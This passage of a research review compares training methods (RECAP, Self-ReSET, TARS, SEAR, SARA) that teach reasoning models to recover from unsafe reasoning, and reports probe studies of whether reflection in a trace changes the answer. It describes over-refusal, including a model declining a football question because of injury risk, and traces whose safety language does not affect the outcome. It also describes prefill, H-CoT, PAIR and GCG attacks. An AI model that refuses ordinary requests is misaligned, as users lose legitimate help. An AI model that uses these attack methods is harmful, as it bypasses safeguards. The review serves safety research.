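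Longer openings helped up to 500 words. At 700 words, safety on WildJailbreak fell from 83.7% to 80.6% and helpfulness on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 86.8%, although safety on Fortress still rose.

Training with safe openings left the model less safe than training with no openings. For harmful requests from STAR-1, the researchers started the model's reasoning with either the dataset's own safe reasoning or unsafe reasoning from Qwen-1.5B. Safety on WildJailbreak was 89.5% after training with the unsafe openings, 63.4% with no openings and 33.9% with the safe ones. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it learns little about what to do without it. These results rule out the explanation that RECAP works simply because the model sees more text about harmful requests.

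### Recovery with and without visible reflection

RECAP's reward never depends on the trace, but RECAP training still produced more self-reflection in the traces than plain reinforcement learning did. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained self-reflection, such as a revised claim or a remark that an earlier statement was unsafe. When the trace began with a supplied unsafe opening, 83.4% of the RECAP-trained Qwen-14B's traces contained self-reflection, compared with 59.7% after plain reinforcement learning. On WildJailbreak, where the model wrote the whole trace itself, the figures were 74.2% and 43.9%.

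Rewarding safe answers doesn't always lead to more hesitation of this kind. *Beyond SFT* (2025) trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning for safety and then measured how uncertain they were at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". The training lowered that uncertainty on unsafe prompts. The paper describes this as an improvement, with the models moving away from harm more decisively. This result suggests that RECAP's extra reflection comes from the bad openings rather than from the safety reward itself.

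The August 2026 revision adds where the first reflection occurred after an unsafe opening. The model-written part of the trace divides as follows:

| Part of the trace after the opening | First reflection occurs here |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 31.1% |
| Second quarter | 32.1% |
| Third quarter | 24.8% |
| Last quarter | 12.0% |

If the model had only learned to react to the point where the supplied text stops, nearly all of these reflections would fall in the first quarter. One published trace shows why a late reflection can be useful. A user asked for 3D-printing designs and spelled out "bump stocks for AR-15" in circled letters. The RECAP-trained model decoded the letters, then wrote "But wait", considered whether such files might be illegal, and declined. The model trained without RECAP also decoded the letters but kept looking for designs. The request looked harmless until it was decoded,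 so the model had no sound basis for refusing in its first sentence.

These results do not show that reflection caused the safe answers. The RECAP-trained Qwen-14B answered safely after 98.1% of the unsafe openings, but only 83.4% of its traces contained reflection, so at least one request in seven got a safe answer without reflection.

A printed example with a harmless request has the same feature, in that the model recovered from a refusal without retracting it. The model was asked how to kill a Python process and given an opening that said it should refuse. It continued by writing that it would give no instructions, but then listed ways to stop the process and included them in its answer.

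The strongest evidence comes from an attack in which Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with unsafe reasoning and closed it, so that the model had to start its answer immediately. The RECAP models still answered safely 98.1% (Llama) and 96.5% (Qwen) of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after plain reinforcement learning. When the models could continue the trace, the plainly trained models scored 7 to 9 points higher, but the RECAP models scored less than 2 points higher. The RECAP models reflected more often, yet they seem to have depended less on visible thinking after the unsafe opening.

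In another attack, the researchers let the Llama model recover, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the unsafe opening again. After three rounds, the safety score was 97.4% with RECAP and 69.7% with plain reinforcement learning.

### Restarting from the model's own unsafe moments

*Self-ReSET* criticizes RECAP for preparing its openings before training begins. Another model's mistakes cover only some of the ways the trained model can go wrong. The trained model's own mistakes also change as it learns, so it may soon stop writing openings that were typical at the start.

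Self-ReSET collects new openings throughout training. The model first responds to ordinary requests, 16 times each. A streaming safety classifier then labels every token in each finished trace according to whether the reasoning up to that point is safe. If the classifier labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, the software cuts the trace at the first of them and stores the request with the reasoning up to the cut.

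These pieces go into a buffer that holds 256 of them. When it is full, each new piece pushes out the oldest, which keeps the collection close to what the current model writes. Whenever the buffer contains anything, training draws from it before it turns to new requests. The model restarts from the stored reasoning and writes 16 continuations, each with a simple reward:

| Request | Final answer | Reward |
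|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | 1 |
| Harmless | Unsafe, or a refusal | 0 |

Self-ReSET updates the model the same way RECAP does. It does not collect new unsafe moments from these restarts, so errors can't compound. Despite its name, it uses no reset token, and the model has to continue from its unsafe reasoning.

For the burglary request, the classifier might flag the point where a trace starts to explain which locks are weakest. The model would then practise continuing from that sentence in its own words, and would get the reward only if it ended without helping with the burglary.

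The classifier is less reliable than its headline figure suggests. In a test on 2,935 partial traces, GPT-4o judged 94.2% of those it flagged to be unsafe. But the reported counts imply that about 88% of all the traces were unsafe, so flagging traces at random would have been right about 88% of the time. The counts also imply that the classifier missed about a third of the unsafe traces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. False alarms do little damage because the reward still depends on the final answer, but misses do more because the model never practises recovering from those kinds of mistakes.

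### How the two methods compare

The Self-ReSET researchers trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. RECAP's code was not available, so they rebuilt the method from its paper, using their own data and yes-or-no reward. They trained the two comparison models for twice as many passes through the data as their own.

| Model and training | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Helpful on XSTest |
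|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, untrained | 48.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-7B, plain RL | 70.5% | 66.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen-7B, RECAP | 74.9% | 69.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen-7B, Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 82.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 48.8% | 48.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-8B, plain RL | 87.8% | 74.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-8B, RECAP | 93.0% | 81.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama-8B, Self-ReSET | 94.6% | 87.7% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% |
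| Qwen3-8B, plain RL | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 80.2% | 62.5% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% |

Self-ReSET was the safest method on both sets of attacks in all three models. On direct harmful requests, it did about as well as the other forms of reinforcement learning, but clearly better with Qwen3-8B on one of the two test sets. Over-refusal stayed low, at 1.6% to 3.6%. It fell in the two distilled models and rose by 2.4 points in Qwen3-8B.

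The rebuilt RECAP beat plain reinforcement learning on the distilled models but not on Qwen3-8B. According to *Self-ReSET*, a stronger model's own reasoning differs more from the fixed openings, which in this case came from the weaker Qwen-7B. The result fits that explanation. But a rival group's reconstruction is limited evidence against RECAP, and on the Llama model it showed the same kind of gain as the original paper.

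A model could score higher on jailbreaks because it starts reasoning more safely, as well as because it recovers better. *Self-ReSET* shows one trace in which the trained model refuses almost at once and does not change course, and presents this as a sign that the training also improves the first judgement. To test recovery separately, the researchers made the models continue from unsafe traces written in response to WildJailbreak prompts and cut at different lengths. The table gives the share of safe answers.

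| Model and training | After 50 tokens | After 250 tokens | After the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, untrained | 13.7% | 11.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-7B, plain RL | 31.3% | 17.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen-7B, RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 17.9% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama-8B, plain RL | 52.8% | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama-8B, RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 40.7% |
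| Llama-8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 7.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, plain RL | 56.6% | 48.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

The paper describes Self-ReSET's recovery as stable across lengths of unsafe reasoning. This holds for Qwen3-8B, but the distilled Qwen-7B recovered only about half as often from a complete unsafe trace as from 50 tokens of one.

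RECAP's scores here are far below the 98.7% that Peng and colleagues measured on the Llama model. Their test used direct requests, whose harm is obvious on a second look, and nobody had checked that its openings were unsafe. The later test combined jailbreak prompts with traces selected for being unsafe. Recovery rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model had to recover from.

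The hardest test was H-CoT, an attack that supplies fake but legitimate-looking reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Both methods failed on it most of the time. Llama-8B answered safely in 37% of cases after Self-ReSET and 10.5% after RECAP. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 23.5% and 2%.

### An unsafe opening need not fix the outcome

Both RECAP and Self-ReSET make models more likely to recover from unsafe reasoning. When trained and untrained models continued from the same unsafe text, the trained ones refused much more often. They also stayed about as helpful on harmless requests, so they were not just refusing everything. This is direct evidence that training can weaken whatever makes an ordinary model comply once its reasoning has turned unsafe.

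It is less clear what replaces that commitment. A model might reconsider as it thinks, which is the aim of re-check training, or it might learn to give less weight to its trace when the request is harmful and decide from the request alone. In the second case, the unsafe opening would lose its influence, but so would any safety reasoning that came after it. RECAP's results with a closed trace are compatible with the second possibility, since the models refused almost as often when they could not think any further. The decoded gun-part request is evidence against it, because the model needed its own reasoning to detect the harm.

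Under both RECAP and Self-ReSET, a model earns the full reward whether it writes a careful correction or moves straight from burglary advice to a refusal. As with deliberative alignment, such a reward makes visible re-checks more common only where they lead to better answers.

A further limit of RECAP is that recovering from an opening someone else supplied may be easier than reconsidering one's own decision. Macar and colleagues found that models tend to disregard sentences they would not have written, so a model could learn to distrust unfamiliar reasoning without becoming more critical of its own. To do this, it would need some ability to tell inserted text from its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that trained chat models recognise and react to their own generations. But in *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues found that the ability to detect inserted text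 was inconsistent across models, shallow, and rarely apparent unless the models were asked about it. Distrust of inserted text is therefore unlikely to explain all of RECAP's effect, and it cannot explain the gains on jailbreaks, where the model wrote the whole trace.

Self-ReSET removes much of this limit. The unsafe reasoning used in training comes from a slightly earlier version of the same model, so restarting from it is nearly the same as continuing it.

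In the recovery test, the trained versions probably continued the untrained model's reasoning rather than their own, because the percentages for all four versions of each model fit a single set of traces (131, 123 and 106 traces for the three models). The paper also reports how often each version recovered from its own unsafe traces, and Self-ReSET again did best. But those traces differed between versions, and a better-trained model may drift less far, which could make recovery easier. In the printed example, a user asks for an Italian puzzle whose solution is a way to fool a breathalyser. The Self-ReSET model calls the request "a bit concerning" near the start, wonders whether the user might be a student, then returns to its concern and refuses. Because it had raised the concern before it drifted, the recovery may have been a return to an early judgement.

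A model may also begin reasoning unsafely before it has committed to complying. Self-ReSET cuts a trace at the first unsafe token, when the outcome may still be open, and neither paper measures where the commitment point lies. Both methods can learn only from partial traces that the model sometimes recovers from and sometimes doesn't. If a model has a 5% chance of recovering from some point in its trace, at least one of 16 continuations will recover about 56% of the time, giving training a recovery to reinforce. At 1%, this happens about 15% of the time. Training can move the commitment point later by making rare recoveries common, but the model learns least from the traces in which it is most firmly committed to complying.

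## Rewarding a model for exploring before it answers safely: SEAR

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) introduces SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), which rewards a model for thinking through the harmful reading of a request and then answering safely. RECAP and Self-ReSET instead treat unsafe reasoning as a mistake that a model should recover from. Kim and Kumar expect SEAR to reduce over-refusal, because a model that has considered what a burglar would want should more easily recognize that someone locked out of their own house wants something else. SEAR builds on TARS, an earlier training recipe from Carnegie Mellon University.

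### TARS and its reward for the answer

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model that wrote no reasoning traces. They fine-tuned it on about 3,600 responses DeepSeek-R1 had written to 1,000 harmful prompts. The example traces did not have to be safe. They used a low learning rate and only three passes through the data to keep the model's traces varied. Heavier fine-tuning reduced the variety available to reinforcement learning, and the resulting models balanced safety and helpfulness less well.

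The reinforcement learning stage used 2,000 prompts. The harmful ones came from public datasets and from automated attacks on the model itself. Half of the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, and the other half were ambiguous, meaning that they resembled harmful requests. The rewards were:

harmful prompt: 1 if h < 0.1, otherwise 1 − h

harmless prompt: σ(preference score)

Here h is the highest harm score that a moderation classifier gives the answer in any category, and the preference score comes from a general model that rates answer quality. A response without a properly marked trace gets no reward, but otherwise the trace doesn't affect the reward.

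Training had to include harmless prompts. When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the responses became much shorter and the model started refusing harmless requests. For example, when asked how to shoot a goal in football, it cited the risk of injury and declined, while a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts answered the question.

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning without traces, all on the same prompts. TARS gave the best balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal. It also did better than Llama-3.1-8B and than circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal state when it begins a harmful answer. The evenly trained TARS model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks when its trace was properly formatted, compared with 73.0% for the fine-tuned model.

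The evidence that TARS models reason in proportion to difficulty is weaker. The traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for requests for unqualified advice, which are harder to judge. But the answers differed even more in length, averaging 165 and 609 tokens, so the models may have reasoned longer just to plan longer answers.

TARS also changed the model's internal state before any reasoning began. The researchers projected activations for attack prompts and harmless XSTest prompts onto a plane and measured the gap between the two groups. Carnegie Mellon University's project page, *TARS*, lists a margin of 2.21 for TARS, 1.45 for preference optimisation, 1.03 for fine-tuning and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without traces. Training a model to reason may therefore have increased early readability, so that less depended on the trace. The measurement is rough because such projections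 distort distances. The attack prompts also ended in machine-generated strings of characters, which could have set them apart from ordinary questions.

### How often traces turn harmful

Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning of current models is often a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined response. To test this, they gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Olmo-3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They scored every trace and answer with the moderation classifier, then sorted the responses into five groups by how harmful the trace was.

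In all four models, most traces fell into the least harmful group. Where traces were more harmful, the answers tended to be more harmful too, so the models seldom moved from harmful reasoning to a safe answer. Kim and Kumar conclude that the models either avoid unsafe ideas or carry them through to the answer, and that both patterns contribute to over-refusal.

The test doesn't establish that the reasoning only approves a decision the model has already made. Every prompt was harmful, so a model that wrote a safe trace may have recognised the danger at once. If harmful traces go with harmful answers, the trace may have caused the answer, or an early decision may have produced both. Distinguishing these requires tracking how the likely outcome changes during thinking, and Ri and colleagues' results on this give the claim better support. Without harmless prompts, the test also can't link either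 habit to over-refusal.

SEAR needs a special reward because these models rarely reasoned harmfully and then refused. An ordinary reward would have little of that behaviour to strengthen.

### Two rewards that pull in opposite directions

SEAR training starts from the lightly fine-tuned TARS model. Half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, with ambiguous prompts making up about a tenth of the harmless half. If h is again the highest harm score, the rewards are:

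trace reward = min(h(trace), 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − h(answer)

helpfulness reward = average score from two judges

Responses to harmful prompts earn the trace and answer rewards. Because of the cap, a trace earns no extra reward for a harmfulness score above 0.3. Responses to harmless prompts earn only the helpfulness reward, which relies on two judges. One rates the quality of the answer, and the other, GPT-5-mini, checks for refusals.

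The trace reward measures harmful content, not whether the model weighs two readings of a request. A model could earn the full reward by planning the burglary, but almost none by considering whether the user might own the house. The reward also applies only to harmful prompts, which usually have no innocent reading, so any benefit for ambiguous requests has to carry over from training on unambiguous ones.

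### Why one combined reward failed

Kim and Kumar first summed the trace and answer rewards and applied the total to every token of the response. Answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as they could get, but the traces kept becoming more harmful. The harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

Next they kept the combined reward but skipped responses whose answers were already as safe as possible. This time the traces became less harmful, the opposite of what the reward was meant to encourage.

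Both failures result from how training compares responses. As in RECAP, a response's tokens are weighted by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. The table shows these weights for four invented responses to the burglary request. SEAR's final version calculates separate weights for the trace and the answer.

| Response | Trace reward | Answer reward | Combined: all tokens | Separate: trace tokens | Separate: answer tokens |
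|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares locks, then refuses | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.15 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Refuses at once | 0 | 1.0 | +0.23 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Refuses at once | 0 | 1.0 | +0.23 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Compares locks, then gives instructions | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.61 | +1.00 | −1.73 |

With the combined reward, the two traces that compare locks receive +1.15 and −1.61, so on balance training discourages the exploration it was meant to encourage. If training also skips the three responses with perfectly safe answers, only the last response remains, and training makes its trace less likely along with its answer. With separate weights for the trace and the answer, training encourages both exploring traces and discourages only the harmful answer.

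The runaway growth in harmful reasoning appears once every answer is safe. Suppose all four answers score 1.0 and the traces score 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The combined weights are then +1.73 for the most harmful trace and −0.58 for each of the others. Because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, a difference of 0.03 pushes the model towards harmful reasoning as strongly as a much larger difference would.

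Separate weights alone would not prevent this, because the trace weights would be just as large. SEAR also skips any response whose answer weight is zero, which here means all four. With separate weights and skipping, traces became moderately more harmful and answers stayed safe. Kim and Kumar don't report a run with separate weights and no skipping, so this success may depend on both.

*GDPO* (2026) identifies a related problem in reinforcement learning generally. Adding several rewards before normalising them erases differences between combinations of rewards. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. SEAR goes further by applying each result to its own part of the text instead of adding them.

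This separation matters for re-checking because, on harmful prompts, a trace earns no extra reward for helping to produce a safe answer. In the table, the trace that leads to burglary instructions gets the same +1.00 as the one that leads to a refusal. Training pushes the answer tokens towards safety whatever the trace contains. It favours reasoning that improves the answer only on harmless prompts, where one reward covers the whole response.

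### What the 1.5B model achieved

Kim and Kumar trained SEAR four times and averaged the weights of the four models, because training with opposing rewards tends to oscillate. They did the same for two comparison models, one trained with the combined reward and one with the answer reward alone, which reproduces TARS.

To measure harmful compliance, they attacked the models with PAIR and GCG. For over-refusal, they used harmless prompts from XSTest, Fortress and a third set, FalseReject. They summarise the share of attacks resisted, d, and the share of harmless prompts answered, c, in one score:

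score = √((d² + c²) / 2)

A separate test replaced the start of the trace with several sentences of harmful reasoning from a Qwen3 model whose refusals had been removed. The last two columns give the safety of the answers after this prefill, on Fortress and on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests.

| Model | Score on both error rates | Safety after prefill, ClearHarm | Safety after prefill, Fortress |
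|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Combined reward, 1.5B | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer reward only, 1.5B | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.752 | 0.659 |

SEAR had the best overall score, ahead of a TARS model more than four times its size and of models trained with SafeChain and SafeKey. It also kept its general abilities better than the two comparison models did. The comparison did not include RECAP, which is the closest to SEAR in purpose.

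The single score does not show how SEAR improved. A score of 0.930 could come from 7% harmful compliance and 7% over-refusal, or from 1% and 13%. The combined-reward version, which had gone wrong in training, already achieved nearly half of the gain over the answer-only model.

The prefill results support a modest benefit from exploration. SEAR beat the answer-only model by 3 to 5 points but the combined-reward model by less than 2. Its much larger lead over Qwen3-32B is weak evidence that exploration helps, since the answer-only model also beat Qwen3-32B easily. The moderation classifier that supplied the training reward also judged this test, so the results favour all three trained models over the Qwen3 ones.

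Kim and Kumar also tried training by imitation, much as AdvChain does. They had one model write harmful reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash continue it towards a safe answer, then fine-tuned the TARS starting model on the results. This model did worse than SEAR, especially against jailbreaks, so SEAR's practice on its own responses seems to have mattered.

### A late turn can follow an early decision

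When Kim and Kumar repeated their test on 1,000 harmful prompts, SEAR produced harmful reasoning traces far more often than other safety-trained models but still tended to answer safely. Harmful reasoning therefore need not lead to a harmful answer, though the test doesn't show that the reasoning helped the model decide.

A model could learn a fixed routine of writing harmful planning and then refusing, which would take no more thought than opening with "I cannot". SEAR's high score on harmless prompts rules out the simplest version, in which the model refuses every request. The model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it could do so while reading them and then write the harmful planning anyway.

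The example printed in the paper gives some reason to suspect this. A user supplies a guide to blackmail, and the model starts working through its steps. About halfway through the trace, the model notes that this is illegal and it should refuse. It then returns to how to structure the threats before deciding again to stop. The planning after the first decision can't have informed that decision, but it could still have added to the trace's reward. The model never considers whether the user might have an innocent purpose.

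Kim and Kumar ran two checks on whether SEAR's exploration was an empty routine. In the first, a judge model scored how deeply each trace explored the topic of its prompt. On harmful prompts, SEAR averaged 0.866, compared with 0.832 for TARS and 0.865 for the starting model. SEAR was also close to the other two models on ordinary and ambiguous prompts. In the second check, the judge read only SEAR's trace and always picked the right prompt from ten candidates.

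These checks rule out a stock paragraph of harmful text that the model pastes into every trace. The exploration could still be a rubber stamp in Kim and Kumar's original sense, because a trace can discuss the request in detail without affecting the answer. One test would be to remove the exploration from traces on ambiguous prompts, or replace it with neutral text, and see whether over-refusal rises, but they don't report doing this.

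### Harmful text in the trace

Even if the exploration helps, it can put harmful content in the trace. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls a response a "leak" when unsafe reasoning comes before a safe answer. In one example, a user asks how to poison food, and the model considers doses, ways to mask the taste and ways to avoid detection before it refuses. If users can see the trace, or software stores it or passes it to other tools, the refusal comes too late to contain that content. In all 15 reasoning models tested, the average trace was more harmful than the average answer, but the largest gap was only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

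SEAR makes leaks more common by design. It caps the reward for them, but the cap applies to a classifier's score, not to how much the text would help someone do harm. Harmful reasoning would also be a poor warning sign in a SEAR model, because a monitor that looked for it would often flag responses that end in a refusal.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, take the opposite approach. Their method, SARA, rewards a model for recognising harm early in the trace:

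reward = ½ · (trace safety) · (1 − k/N) + ½ · (answer safety)

Here N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that both recognises the harm and acts on it. In a 20-sentence trace, the factor is 0.9 if the model recognises the burglary and acts on it after two sentences, and 0.2 if it does so after sixteen.

SARA also reduced over-refusal. The researchers trained a distilled Qwen3-8B with SARA and with RECAP on the same 2,000 prompts. The helpfulness score on a difficult set of harmless prompts was 91.2 with SARA, 67.0 with RECAP and 67.6 before training. On XSTest, the scores were 88.0, 76.0 and 66.5 respectively. A 14-billion-parameter model rarely over-refused before training, and the two methods did about equally well on it. SARA's answers to harmful prompts were slightly less safe than RECAP's, at 95.4% against 98.8% for the 8B model.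 Rewarding only early recognition lowered SARA's figure to 87.4%, so the reward for the answer was still necessary.

SEAR rewards harmful reasoning and SARA penalises it, yet each improved on a model rewarded only for its answers. Less over-refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model needs to explore the harmful reading first. Neither group compared the two methods directly by applying both to the same model and prompts.

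## Testing whether safety checks in the trace change the outcome

There is evidence that most methods for training models to re-check safety make them refuse more attacks, and that a few increase the amount of reflection in their traces. Both could happen without the reflection ever affecting an answer. Ri and colleagues examined whether reflection affects answers in four open reasoning models. They then applied nine published safety methods to the same models and repeated several of the measurements.

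The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Olmo-3-7B-Think, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and all 500 attacks in Fortress, because the better-aligned models already refuse most ordinary harmful requests. They measured over-refusal with 2,885 harmless prompts from three collections that test for it. Four safety classifiers, which were not given the trace, voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

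### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the final answer, often hundreds of words later, would be a refusal. They tested the probe only on prompts that were not in its training data.

Their main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Suppose three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered prompts score 0.5 and 0.2. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the AUROC is 1 when every refused prompt scores higher than every answered one.

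The probes reached 0.84 to 0.95. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on refusals and their accuracy on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the harmful prompts. A probe that always predicted compliance would be right on 87% of those prompts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

As a control, the researchers trained a second probe on the identity of the first token instead of the activations. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60, so the first token alone does not reliably predict the outcome. But this control is easy to pass. In Olmo, the text-only probe scored exactly 0.500, which suggests that the model almost always starts with the same word. A stricter control would train a classifier on the words of the request. If it predicted refusal as well as the activation probe, the activations might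 contain little more than the request's resemblance to others the model refuses.

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the request. The probes predicted poorly for most of the request and improved sharply near the end. Ri and colleagues interpret this as the model consolidating its decision just before it starts to think. The late improvement may also mean that a model can't judge a request until it has read most of it.

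A probe at the first token can predict refusals accurately even when the trace decides many of the outcomes. For example, a hypothetical model always refuses 30% of requests and always answers another 30%, while the trace decides the remaining 40% with even odds. The best possible probe would give these groups scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. Its AUROC would be 0.92 and its balanced accuracy 80%, both within the ranges that Ri and colleagues measured. Their probe scores are therefore compatible with a model whose trace decides 40% of requests.

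The dip in separation between refusing and complying traces midway through thinking also appeared in five more models, including Qwen3-32B and the distilled Llama-8B. The researchers measured separation as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the variation within the groups. Halfway through, each trace has reached a different word of a different argument, which adds variation within both groups and lowers the measure even if the activations still carry information about the outcome. The dip is therefore weaker evidence against Yin's plateau than it first appears.

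### How much the first fifth of a trace settles

To find out what thinking adds, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight traces per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. From every cut, and from the complete trace, they generated eight answers and calculated

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse. An even split, with q = 0.5, gives 1. If q is 0.95 the result is 0.19, and if all the answers agree it is 0. Eight coin tosses seldom split exactly evenly, so answers decided by a fair coin would average 0.875.

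The variance was already below 0.2 in all four models when the first 20% of the trace was fixed, and it fell further as the fixed part grew. Ri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly complete their initial line of thought and rarely revise it.

The average can be low even if some openings leave the outcome undecided. For example, it would be 0.2 if 77% of the openings each determined the outcome and the other 23% left both outcomes equally likely.

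The fair coin is also the wrong baseline for the question of what thinking contributes. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time whatever it thinks, the variance is about 0.08 before the trace begins, and a low value after 20% of the trace says nothing about the trace. What matters is how much the uncertainty falls. If Q is the refusal rate over all traces for one request, then

4Q(1 − Q) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 · (variance of q between openings)

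The left side is the uncertainty before any thinking. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the opening is fixed, and the second is the uncertainty that fixing the opening removes.

| Invented request | Uncertainty before thinking | Remaining after the opening | Decided by the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the openings give q = 0.95, half give q = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
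| Every opening gives q = 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

Both requests have the same continuation variance, even though the opening almost entirely determines the outcome for one and has no effect on it for the other. Ri and colleagues report only continuation variance, averaged over all prompts, so their result can't distinguish these cases.

The same equation resolves an apparent conflict with Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found that answers vary less once the whole trace is fixed. Fixing the whole trace also fixes its first fifth. If different openings lead to different outcomes, as they did for the identity-theft request, then the trace affects the outcome even though the outcome is settled early.

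The variance also doesn't show whether the model mostly refuses or mostly complies. The paper's description suggests that the model answered directly from the cut trace, without finishing its thinking. If so, a trace could lead to 95% refusals when cut after one fifth and 5% when complete, and the variance would be 0.19 both times. Similarly, Yin and colleagues' models refused more often when the researchers cut their thinking short. A low variance after 20% of the trace then means that the partial trace already implies an answer, but later thinking could still reverse it.

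Ri and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing answers with and without thinking. They generated 32 answers to each prompt in each condition and took the majority outcome. Thinking changed that outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. No model improved on both error rates, compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones. With thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of prompt, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

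Forcing the models to think past the point where they would normally stop changed little. This may be partly because the test used hard prompts. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that extended thinking helped much less on jailbreaks than on direct requests.

### Changes of stance inside a trace

A model might write "I should refuse" in one sentence and start planning an answer in the next. To see whether such shifts matter, Ri and colleagues took 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and had each model write four traces per prompt. Three commercial models then labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral.

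Wherever a trace changed from one leaning to the other, the researchers cut it after the last sentence with the old stance and again after the last sentence with the new one. They generated 100 answers from each cut and calculated

effect = s · (refusal rate after the change − refusal rate before it)

Here s is +1 when the text turns towards refusal and −1 when it turns towards compliance, so the effect is positive when the answers move in the same direction as the text. Suppose a burglary trace leads to 20 refusals in 100 before a passage pointing out that the user never claimed to own the house, and 75 in 100 after it. The effect of that passage is +0.55.

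15–34% of the traces contained a change of stance, and 71–92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. Among the changes that had a significant effect, 87–98% moved the answers in the direction the text indicated.

The paper's averages per trace also show how the models differ:

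| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with an effect per trace | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason about written policies, changed its stance least often, but its changes were more than three times as likely to affect the outcome as Qwen3-8B's. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' observation that the model settled gradually. GPT-OSS-20B still had slightly fewer changes that affected the outcome per trace than any other model, so policy training had not made it deliberate more often.

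This is the most direct evidence that much of the safety language in current traces does not influence the answer. It probably overstates the share of stance changes that have no effect, for two reasons. First, all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences in a check of the labels. A majority vote removes some errors, but each remaining error can add a change of stance that never happened and so could not affect the answer. Second, with 100 answers from each cut, an ordinary significance test would miss a real shift from 50% to 60%.

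The test also covers only one form of deliberation. Under this definition, a model has not changed its stance if it stays neutral while working out what the user wants and then turns against the request. OpenAI's o1 example, in which the model decoded a request and then refused it, might not have counted as a change.

### Six training methods on the same four models

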